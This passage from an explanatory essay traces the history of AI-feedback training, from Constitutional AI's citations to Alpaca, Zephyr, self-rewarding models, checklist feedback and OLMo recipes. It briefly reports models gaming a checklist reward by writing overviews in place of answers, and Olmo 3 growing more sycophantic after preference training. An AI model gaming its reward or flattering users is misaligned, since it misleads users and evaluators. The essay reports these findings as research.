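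### Dates and citations together

The table lists these works and the instruction-tuning and data-generation papers that the account credits, in order of release. The last column shows whether *Constitutional AI* cites each one.

| Date | Work | Where the researchers worked | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | RLHF from comparisons of behaviour | OpenAI and DeepMind | Yes |
| May 2018 | Debate | OpenAI | Yes |
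| October 2018 | Amplification | OpenAI | Yes |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | No |
| January 2021 | First InstructGPT model in use | OpenAI | Through the 2022 paper |
| March 2021 | *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* | LMU Munich | No |
| April 2021 | Natural Instructions | Allen Institute for AI and universities | No |
| June 2021 | Ethical advice (Zhao and colleagues) | UCLA and Allen Institute for AI | Yes |
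| September 2021 | FLAN | Google | No |
| October 2021 | T0 | BigScience | No |
| December 2021 | Prompted assistant | Anthropic | Yes |
| January 2022 | Chain of thought | Google | Yes |
| February 2022 | Red teaming with language models | DeepMind and New York University | Yes |
| March 2022 | InstructGPT paper | OpenAI | Yes |
| April 2022 | RLHF assistants | Anthropic | Yes |
| April 2022 | Language feedback (Scheurer and colleagues) | New York University and others | Yes |
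| May 2022 | "Let's think step by step" | University of Tokyo and Google | Yes |
| June 2022 | Self-critique (Saunders and colleagues) | OpenAI | Yes |
| September 2022 | Sparrow | DeepMind | Yes |
| October 2022 | Self-improvement | Google and University of Illinois | Yes |
| 15 December 2022 | Constitutional AI | Anthropic | |
| 19 December 2022 | Unnatural Instructions | Tel Aviv University and Meta | No |
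| 20 December 2022 | Self-Instruct | University of Washington and others | No |

Bai and colleagues cited academic work, including two university-led papers for the stage that made their method new. But they cited none of the four papers that usually appear in the account.

### Links between people

The contribution statement in *Constitutional AI* credits the main ideas to Jared Kaplan, who worked them out by talking with Saurav Kadavath, Amanda Askell and Yuntao Bai. Kaplan also ran some of the first experiments. Bai then developed the method further and did most of the remaining experiments. The statement doesn't cover what any of them had been reading.

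In its statement, Anthropic also says the ideas grew out of conversations with other staff, and names Ethan Perez and Sam Bowman. Perez had worked on language feedback at New York University with Scheurer and colleagues, and had led the red-teaming study in which a base model wrote questions for a chatbot. Constitutional AI's revisions are close to the language-feedback work, and its generated red-team prompts are close to the questions in the red-teaming study. Perez is the most direct personal link between university research and Anthropic's method. Bowman, a professor at New York University, is another, and Scheurer and colleagues thank Bowman for advice on their paper.

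The links to OpenAI are at least as strong. Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2017 RLHF paper and the 2018 proposals for amplification and debate before co-founding Anthropic, so when Bai and colleagues cite those proposals, they are citing work that one of them co-wrote. After the founders left OpenAI, Jan Leike and Jeff Wu, who both worked on InstructGPT and on the self-critique paper, commented on a draft of Anthropic's December 2021 paper. Wu also advised Scheurer and colleagues.

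Constitutional AI doesn't cite FLAN, but it cites other papers by FLAN's authors. Jason Wei led both FLAN and the chain-of-thought paper. Maarten Bosma, FLAN's second author, worked on the chain-of-thought paper and two others that Constitutional AI cites, LaMDA and an earlier study of written reasoning. Anthropic's researchers were clearly reading work by FLAN's authors, which makes it more likely that they remembered FLAN but doesn't show that they used it.

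Daniel Khashabi worked on Natural Instructions, then on Ethical-Advice Taker, and later with Wang and colleagues on Self-Instruct. Constitutional AI cites Ethical-Advice Taker, which came out 18 months before Self-Instruct, so this sequence does not show a path from Self-Instruct to Constitutional AI. Natural Instructions could have had an indirect influence through Ethical-Advice Taker, although Zhao and colleagues cite it only among work they consider remotely relevant. Schick similarly worked on self-diagnosis and generated sentence pairs before Unnatural Instructions. These links suggest a small field in which the same people worked on instructions, generated data and ethical behaviour, so ideas could have passed between projects without being cited.

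### The case for academic influence

The best argument for academic influence on Constitutional AI is that a documented route connects it to FLAN and T0 through one paper on language feedback. In that paper, Scheurer and colleagues needed a model that could revise a text on request, and they cited T0, FLAN and InstructGPT as evidence that models can follow instructions. Eight months later, after discussing their ideas with a member of Scheurer's team, Bai and colleagues published Constitutional AI, which they call very similar to the earlier method.

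Anthropic's researchers had also known for a year that two separate groups had taught models to carry out unfamiliar written tasks. That could have made it seem worthwhile to write a principle in ordinary English and expect a model to apply it. People rarely cite this kind of influence, because a researcher who has come to take an ability for granted may not remember which paper was persuasive. Bai and colleagues did leave out at least one paper they depended on, the GPT-3 paper.

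### The case against it

The link from FLAN and T0 to Constitutional AI through work on language feedback is weaker than it looks. Scheurer and colleagues used InstructGPT to write the summaries and revisions, and fine-tuned GPT-3. They used no model trained on FLAN or T0 data. They could have run the same experiments, citing only InstructGPT, if neither collection had existed. The university researchers contributed the procedure, but it relied on InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions, which came from OpenAI's labelers.

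Anthropic's researchers also had better evidence than FLAN or T0 that models could follow written instructions. Askell had worked on InstructGPT, and the company had since built its own assistants. OpenAI's tests of GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0 data gave Anthropic little reason to copy those datasets.

The similarities between these projects may come mostly from GPT-3, which everyone involved had studied. Self-Instruct and Constitutional AI both have a base model extend a short list of examples. This is weak evidence of borrowing, because few-shot prompting makes the technique fairly obvious, and Perez and colleagues had published a version of it in February 2022. The same goes for asking a model to judge a text. Schick's group, OpenAI and Anthropic all read a judgment from the probabilities of the possible answers, but the GPT-3 paper had already scored multiple-choice questions by comparing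 probabilities.

On balance, premise 3 has little support, even as a claim about where the idea came from. FLAN and T0 may have added to Anthropic's confidence, but the researchers had learned the same thing more directly from their own work and from OpenAI's. As for premise 5, academic influence is easier to defend for the papers that Bai and colleagues cite, especially the one on language feedback, which showed that a model could improve by training on its own revisions of a text. But people wrote the feedback in that study, so it did not show that a model could also write the criticism.

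Anthropic may hold better evidence, since Kaplan's initial experiments probably left dated prompts and notes. If the earliest ones date from after April 2022 and ask a model to criticise and rewrite an answer, it becomes more likely that Scheurer and colleagues influenced the work. If they start with a base model choosing between two answers, that would suggest the idea came from GPT-3 and Anthropic's own work on preference models.

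## How later AI feedback methods came to depend on instruction data

From 2023 on, researchers outside Anthropic and OpenAI built their own AI feedback systems. The origins of these systems are much easier to trace because the papers name the models and datasets they started from. Nearly all started from an instruction-tuned model, and several used training data generated with Self-Instruct or a similar procedure.

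### Alpaca

LLaMA, which Meta released in February 2023, was a strong base model that many researchers could run themselves. Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about language models, thought its biggest weakness was its lack of instruction tuning. On 13 March, a group at Stanford announced an instruction-tuned version that had cost less than $600 to make.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) started from the same 175 seed tasks as Self-Instruct. The main difference was that Alpaca generated its data with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions, whereas Self-Instruct had used base GPT-3. The model wrote 52,000 instructions with answers for under $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on this data took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost under $100.

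The stronger model also simplified the procedure. According to Stanford's notes on the code, text-davinci-003 received an explicit list of requirements and wrote 20 instructions at a time, with one example for each. The group stopped treating classification tasks separately.

Five student authors then compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. This was a small test on single requests, and Alpaca still made plain errors, such as naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. But academic groups had lacked an accessible model of this kind, and now they could make one in an afternoon. Alpaca involved no AI feedback, but it made instruction tuning, the stage before feedback, cheap.

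### Google's comparison of AI and human labels

Lee and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful conversation and harmless conversation. The posts and conversations came from datasets published by OpenAI and Anthropic, which also included pairs of answers and human choices between them. The judge was the largest version of Google's PaLM 2, and the model being trained was the smallest. Every judge in the study had been instruction-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning.

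Human raters preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels to those from a supervised baseline 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human labels. For helpful conversation the figures were 63% and 64%, and raters had no clear preference when they compared the two trained models directly. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Combining both kinds of label did no better than using human labels alone.

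Instruction tuning seems to have partly replaced the few-shot examples used in Constitutional AI. Without examples, the judge agreed with people on 76.1% of summaries, and two examples lowered this slightly, to 75.7%. Examples helped only with harmlessness, where agreement rose from 69.4% to 72.1%.

The size of the judge mattered more. On pairs of summaries, the large, small and extra-small versions of PaLM 2 matched human preferences 78.0%, 73.8% and 62.7% of the time, while people agreed with each other 73% to 77% of the time. Yet raters still preferred the model trained with the extra-small judge to the baseline 68% of the time, which was not significantly below 71%. Apparently even a fairly inaccurate judge can be useful if it makes enough comparisons.

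Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the preference model. During reinforcement learning, the judge scored each new answer from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. For helpful conversation, the judge and the starting model were exactly the same model. Raters preferred the result to the starting model 66% of the time, so the model had improved through its own feedback.

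### UltraFeedback and Zephyr

Google used its own models for feedback. Most academic groups had no model of that quality to judge responses, so they paid to use GPT-4. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected GPT-4's judgments on a large scale and published them in *UltraFeedback*.

UltraFeedback took 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. Three collections of chat prompts, some written by people and some by models, supplied about 40,000. Most of the rest came from Google's Flan 2022 collection, with 10 instructions for each of its many tasks. Instruction datasets from academic language research thus directly supplied prompts for AI feedback.

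Four models answered each instruction, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from Alpaca to GPT-4. Each model first received a written principle, such as one about honesty, to make the answers more varied. GPT-4 then read all four answers together, scored each from 1 to 5 for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave a reason for every score.

On a sample of 400 comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with individual people 59.7% of the time, about as often as the people agreed with each other. Guessing would have given 33%, because ties were allowed. Cui and colleagues used the scores to train a preference model, which they then used to improve UltraLM, a version of LLaMA tuned on model-written conversations. UltraLM's average win rate on three tests rose from 52.9% to 69.7%, with GPT-4 as the judge.

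On a smaller sample, people gave the improved model an average of 64.3%, close to GPT-4's 67.3%, but the two disagreed widely on some sets of questions. On one set, people favoured the model 46% of the time, while GPT-4 favoured it 61% of the time. On another, people favoured it more often than GPT-4 did. Researchers have still kept using the dataset, for example in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025).

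Zephyr, from the company Hugging Face, used the same data and provides the clearest test of whether instruction tuning has to come first. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, started from Mistral 7B, a base model. They first fine-tuned it on about 200,000 conversations from UltraChat, a dataset written by GPT-3.5. They then trained it on UltraFeedback by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate preference model or reinforcement learning. For a prompt *x*, a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$, DPO minimises

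$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where π is the model in training, π with the subscript SFT is the model it started from, and σ turns any number into a probability. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, making the better answer ten times as likely and the worse one a tenth as likely lowers it to 0.49.

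The table compares four ways of training Mistral. GPT-4 marked the answers on MT-Bench, and on AlpacaEval it compared them with text-davinci-003's.

| Training after pretraining | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| UltraChat only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| UltraChat, then imitating the best UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| UltraChat, then AI feedback | 7.00 | 86.1% |

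Tunstall and colleagues, including Nathan Lambert, conclude that models can't learn from feedback at all without supervised fine-tuning first. Lambert's textbook makes a similar claim.

The feedback-only model fails specifically at ending its answers. In a published example, it solved a puzzle about overtaking someone in a race, in the same words as the fully trained model, but then kept printing the markers that open new turns in a conversation. Base GPT-3 had failed in much the same way when it wrote answers for Unnatural Instructions. DPO may be bad at correcting this because both answers in a pair end properly, so comparing them teaches the model little about stopping.

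Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, and a preference model can give low scores to those that ramble. This may be why Anthropic could train its helpful-only model directly from a base model, though that model was also about seven times as large as Mistral. Zephyr is good evidence that DPO on other models' answers needs instruction tuning first, but weaker evidence that AI feedback in general does.

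The table also shows that the feedback added only 0.4 points on AlpacaEval, well within the margin of error. Zephyr's final version, which was trained on the feedback for three times as long, did better on both tests, scoring 7.34 on MT-Bench and 90.6% on AlpacaEval.

### Models that judge their own training data

To avoid relying on a stronger model, Li, Yu and colleagues at Meta (2023) applied back-translation to instructions in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*. They used 502,000 passages from web pages as the outputs. For a passage explaining how to prune roses, for example, their model would write the request that the passage answers.

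LLaMA needed some instruction data before it could do this. The researchers used 3,200 examples from Open Assistant, a dataset written by volunteers, to train one copy of LLaMA to write instructions for given answers and another to follow instructions. The second copy then rated each new pair of instruction and answer on a five-point scale, and only the best 41,821 pairs went into the final round of training. When the researchers skipped the rating, adding more data did not improve the model. The final 65-billion-parameter model beat text-davinci-003 in 83.7% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, while a LLaMA of the same size trained on 9,000 Open Assistant examples won 71.8%.

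Li and colleagues also measured how much a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gained from more data of various kinds. They fitted the win rate *w* to the number of examples *N* with

$$w = \alpha \log N + C$$

The slope α was 6.95 for their own data, 1.99 for Alpaca's and 0.22 for Flan 2022. A tenfold increase in Flan data therefore helped about a thirtieth as much as a tenfold increase in their own data. The tests used chat requests, which, like OpenAI's customer prompts earlier, suit conversational data. But the task collections were still a poor source of training data for a chat assistant in 2023.

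Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, went further and had a model supply its own preferences. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 on 3,200 Open Assistant examples, plus 1,630 examples of judging. Each judging example contained a request, an answer, a short justification and a score out of five. An earlier version of the model had written the justifications and scores, and the researchers kept those that agreed with the volunteers' rankings. Training then repeated four steps:

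1. Llama 2-Chat, Meta's finished chat model, writes new requests by the Self-Instruct method.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each request.
3. The same model scores every answer three times, and the researchers average the scores.
4. DPO trains the model on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its answers more than doubled in length, which may have influenced GPT-4, the judge. The researchers also preferred the later versions in a blind comparison on 50 requests. The model hardly improved at mathematics.

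With instruction data alone, the model agreed with human rankings of answer pairs 65.1% of the time. Adding the small set of judging examples raised this to 78.7%, and the two rounds of training raised it to 81.7%. Without the judging examples, the model often ignored the scoring format or gave nearly everything a 4, so the first round produced 541 usable pairs instead of 3,964 and improved the model far less.

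Instruction tuning alone let the model judge its own answers, but not reliably. Its results also varied greatly with the prompt's wording. It scored 65.1% when the prompt told it to add up points for separate qualities, but 26.6% when it had to choose among five described levels of quality.

In later versions, the dependence on instruction data was harder to see. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), in which the model also judges its own judgments, began with Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta had already instruction-tuned. The model's win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge each step of a solution, and again starts from examples of both kinds.

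### A checklist for every request

In Constitutional AI, people wrote a few principles that applied to all requests. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), based on research done partly at Apple, instead uses a model to write separate criteria for each request. The requests are 130,000 messages that real users sent to chatbots, taken from the WildChat dataset.

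Four small models from Alibaba's open Qwen family first write answers of varying quality. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct uses these to write weighted yes-or-no questions about the ways an answer could fail. It then scores two new answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 25 times on each question, and the researchers average the scores. If a program can check a requirement, such as whether an answer contains the letter R three times, the program's result also counts. DPO training uses the 40% of answer pairs whose scores differ most on at least one question.

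Models can exploit this method, as they can other rewards. In early tests, they sometimes learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The researchers then added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly and in a suitable tone. A general written principle was still useful, even though each request had its own checklist.

Checklist training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on InFoBench, a test of detailed instructions, from 78.1 to 84.1. Training with the same judge but no checklist lowered it from 78.1 to 76.1. On IFEval, which mostly tests formatting requirements, checklist training raised the score from 77.3 to 78.6.

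The researchers also trained the base version of the same model. Its IFEval score rose from 38.7 to 46.2, still far below the instruction-tuned model's score before checklist training. Its InFoBench score rose from 74.8 to 80.5, slightly above the instruction-tuned model's starting score. How much a system depends on earlier instruction tuning therefore varies a lot with the test.

### Who wrote what

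The table lists the instruction data that each system relied on and the source of each part of its training data.

| System | Instruction data that came first | Prompts | Answers | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | OpenAI's, through text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 | None |
| Google's study | Google's tuning of PaLM 2 | People | Mostly earlier models | PaLM 2, instruction-tuned |
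| UltraFeedback and Zephyr | Conversations by GPT-3.5 | People and models | 17 models | GPT-4 |
| Instruction backtranslation | 3,200 human examples | The model itself | People, on web pages | The model itself |
| Self-Rewarding | 3,200 human examples and 1,630 of judging | Llama 2-Chat | The model itself | The model itself |
| Checklist feedback | Alibaba's tuning of Qwen2.5 | People | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and programs |

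Constitutional AI usually used a base model as the judge, but none of these systems did. This was partly for convenience, since by 2023 anyone could get an instruction-tuned model cheaply. Self-Align and the experiments with self-labelling base models show that other methods were still possible.

### Is it feedback or a better teacher?

Zephyr and similar models learned first from answers written by GPT-3.5 and then from the judgments of GPT-4, a much stronger model. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, suspected that the second stage mainly made up for weak answers in the first.

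One study used about 46,000 requests from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, to train several base models in different ways. The usual procedure was supervised fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the requests, followed by feedback from GPT-4 on the rest. For most base models, this beat training on GPT-3.5's answers alone by more than 10 percentage points. But training on GPT-4's answers alone did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 provided both the first-stage answers and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. Results with Claude were similar.

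The tests should have favoured feedback, because the same judge, using the same prompt, both provided the feedback in training and scored the final answers. Sharma and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simple simulation with 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers typically rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Comparing the student's answers with each other can only move it towards the best of them, which are still mostly worse than the teacher's, so the student improves more by copying the teacher.

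The base model also limited performance. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of comparisons after training on feedback about its own answers and 68.5% after training on feedback about Llama 7B's. Llama 7B won only 47.6% even after training on feedback about Mistral's answers.

Some results from other studies count against a general version of this criticism. Lee and colleagues improved a model with feedback from an exact copy of it, and human raters confirmed the gain. Yuan and colleagues also had a model judge its own responses. In the checklist study, training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen to imitate the 72-billion-parameter one lowered its InFoBench score from 78.1 to 73.5, while the larger model's checklist feedback raised it. But the smaller model had already been through Alibaba's own training, so it had less to gain from imitation than a base model would have.

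The criticism therefore seems right about models such as Zephyr, where the first teacher was weak and a better one was available. It doesn't apply well to Constitutional AI, where Anthropic had no stronger model to copy. Sharma and colleagues don't extend it to human feedback, because people can often recognise a better answer than they would take the time to write.

### Copying a proprietary model

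A related concern is that these systems pass on a company's work instead of improving a model through its own feedback. In a LessWrong discussion of *Alpaca*, a reader quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, as saying that people didn't realise "what a big deal it is" that Stanford had retrained LLaMA so cheaply on another model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to develop competitors, which was one reason Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research.

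Zephyr's first version copied habits from the model-written UltraChat data. It tended to begin answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when someone asked how to clean a car, until the researchers filtered the data. As with Unnatural Instructions, Zephyr's data also depended indirectly on human work, because OpenAI had paid people to train the models that wrote and judged it.

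Li and colleagues ranked models that learned from a stronger model separately from those that didn't. By that standard, instruction backtranslation counts as self-improvement but Zephyr doesn't. Self-Rewarding falls in between, because the model judged its own answers but got its new requests from Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained on more than a million human annotations. In a small check, the Self-Rewarding model produced new requests in all 30 trials, which suggests it could have written them itself.

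### Open recipes in 2025 and 2026

The Allen Institute for AI, which helped build Natural Instructions and Self-Instruct, now publishes complete training recipes for its OLMo models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes three stages after pretraining. The first, supervised fine-tuning, uses existing instruction datasets and examples made by asking a model to write requests that suit various invented people. DPO then trains the model on comparisons between answers, some of them its own. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. The researchers removed some model-written instructions that mentioned a cutoff date, because they were paired with answers that began "As an AI language model".

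*Olmo 3* keeps the same three stages. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's fine-tuning data for conversation includes about 302,000 examples from WildChat (where people wrote the requests), 228,000 of using tools and 137,000 of following precise instructions.

The preferences come almost entirely from models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 used 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model and 10,000 pairs of longer conversations built from model-written text. For another 125,000 pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote one answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the other, and the larger model's answer counted as better without any judging. In this comparison stage, the model learns by design from the difference between a strong model and a weak one, as Sharma and colleagues suspected earlier systems did.

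The same study found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after DPO as before it, and reinforcement learning did not undo the change. Training only on the pairs from the two Qwen models produced more sycophancy than training only on the judged pairs.

The order of training stages varies among current recipes. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes the stages of Apertus 1.5, another open model, as supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. One version of Olmo 3, called RL-Zero, skips supervised fine-tuning and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, but that base model had already trained on Flan's instructions during mid-training.
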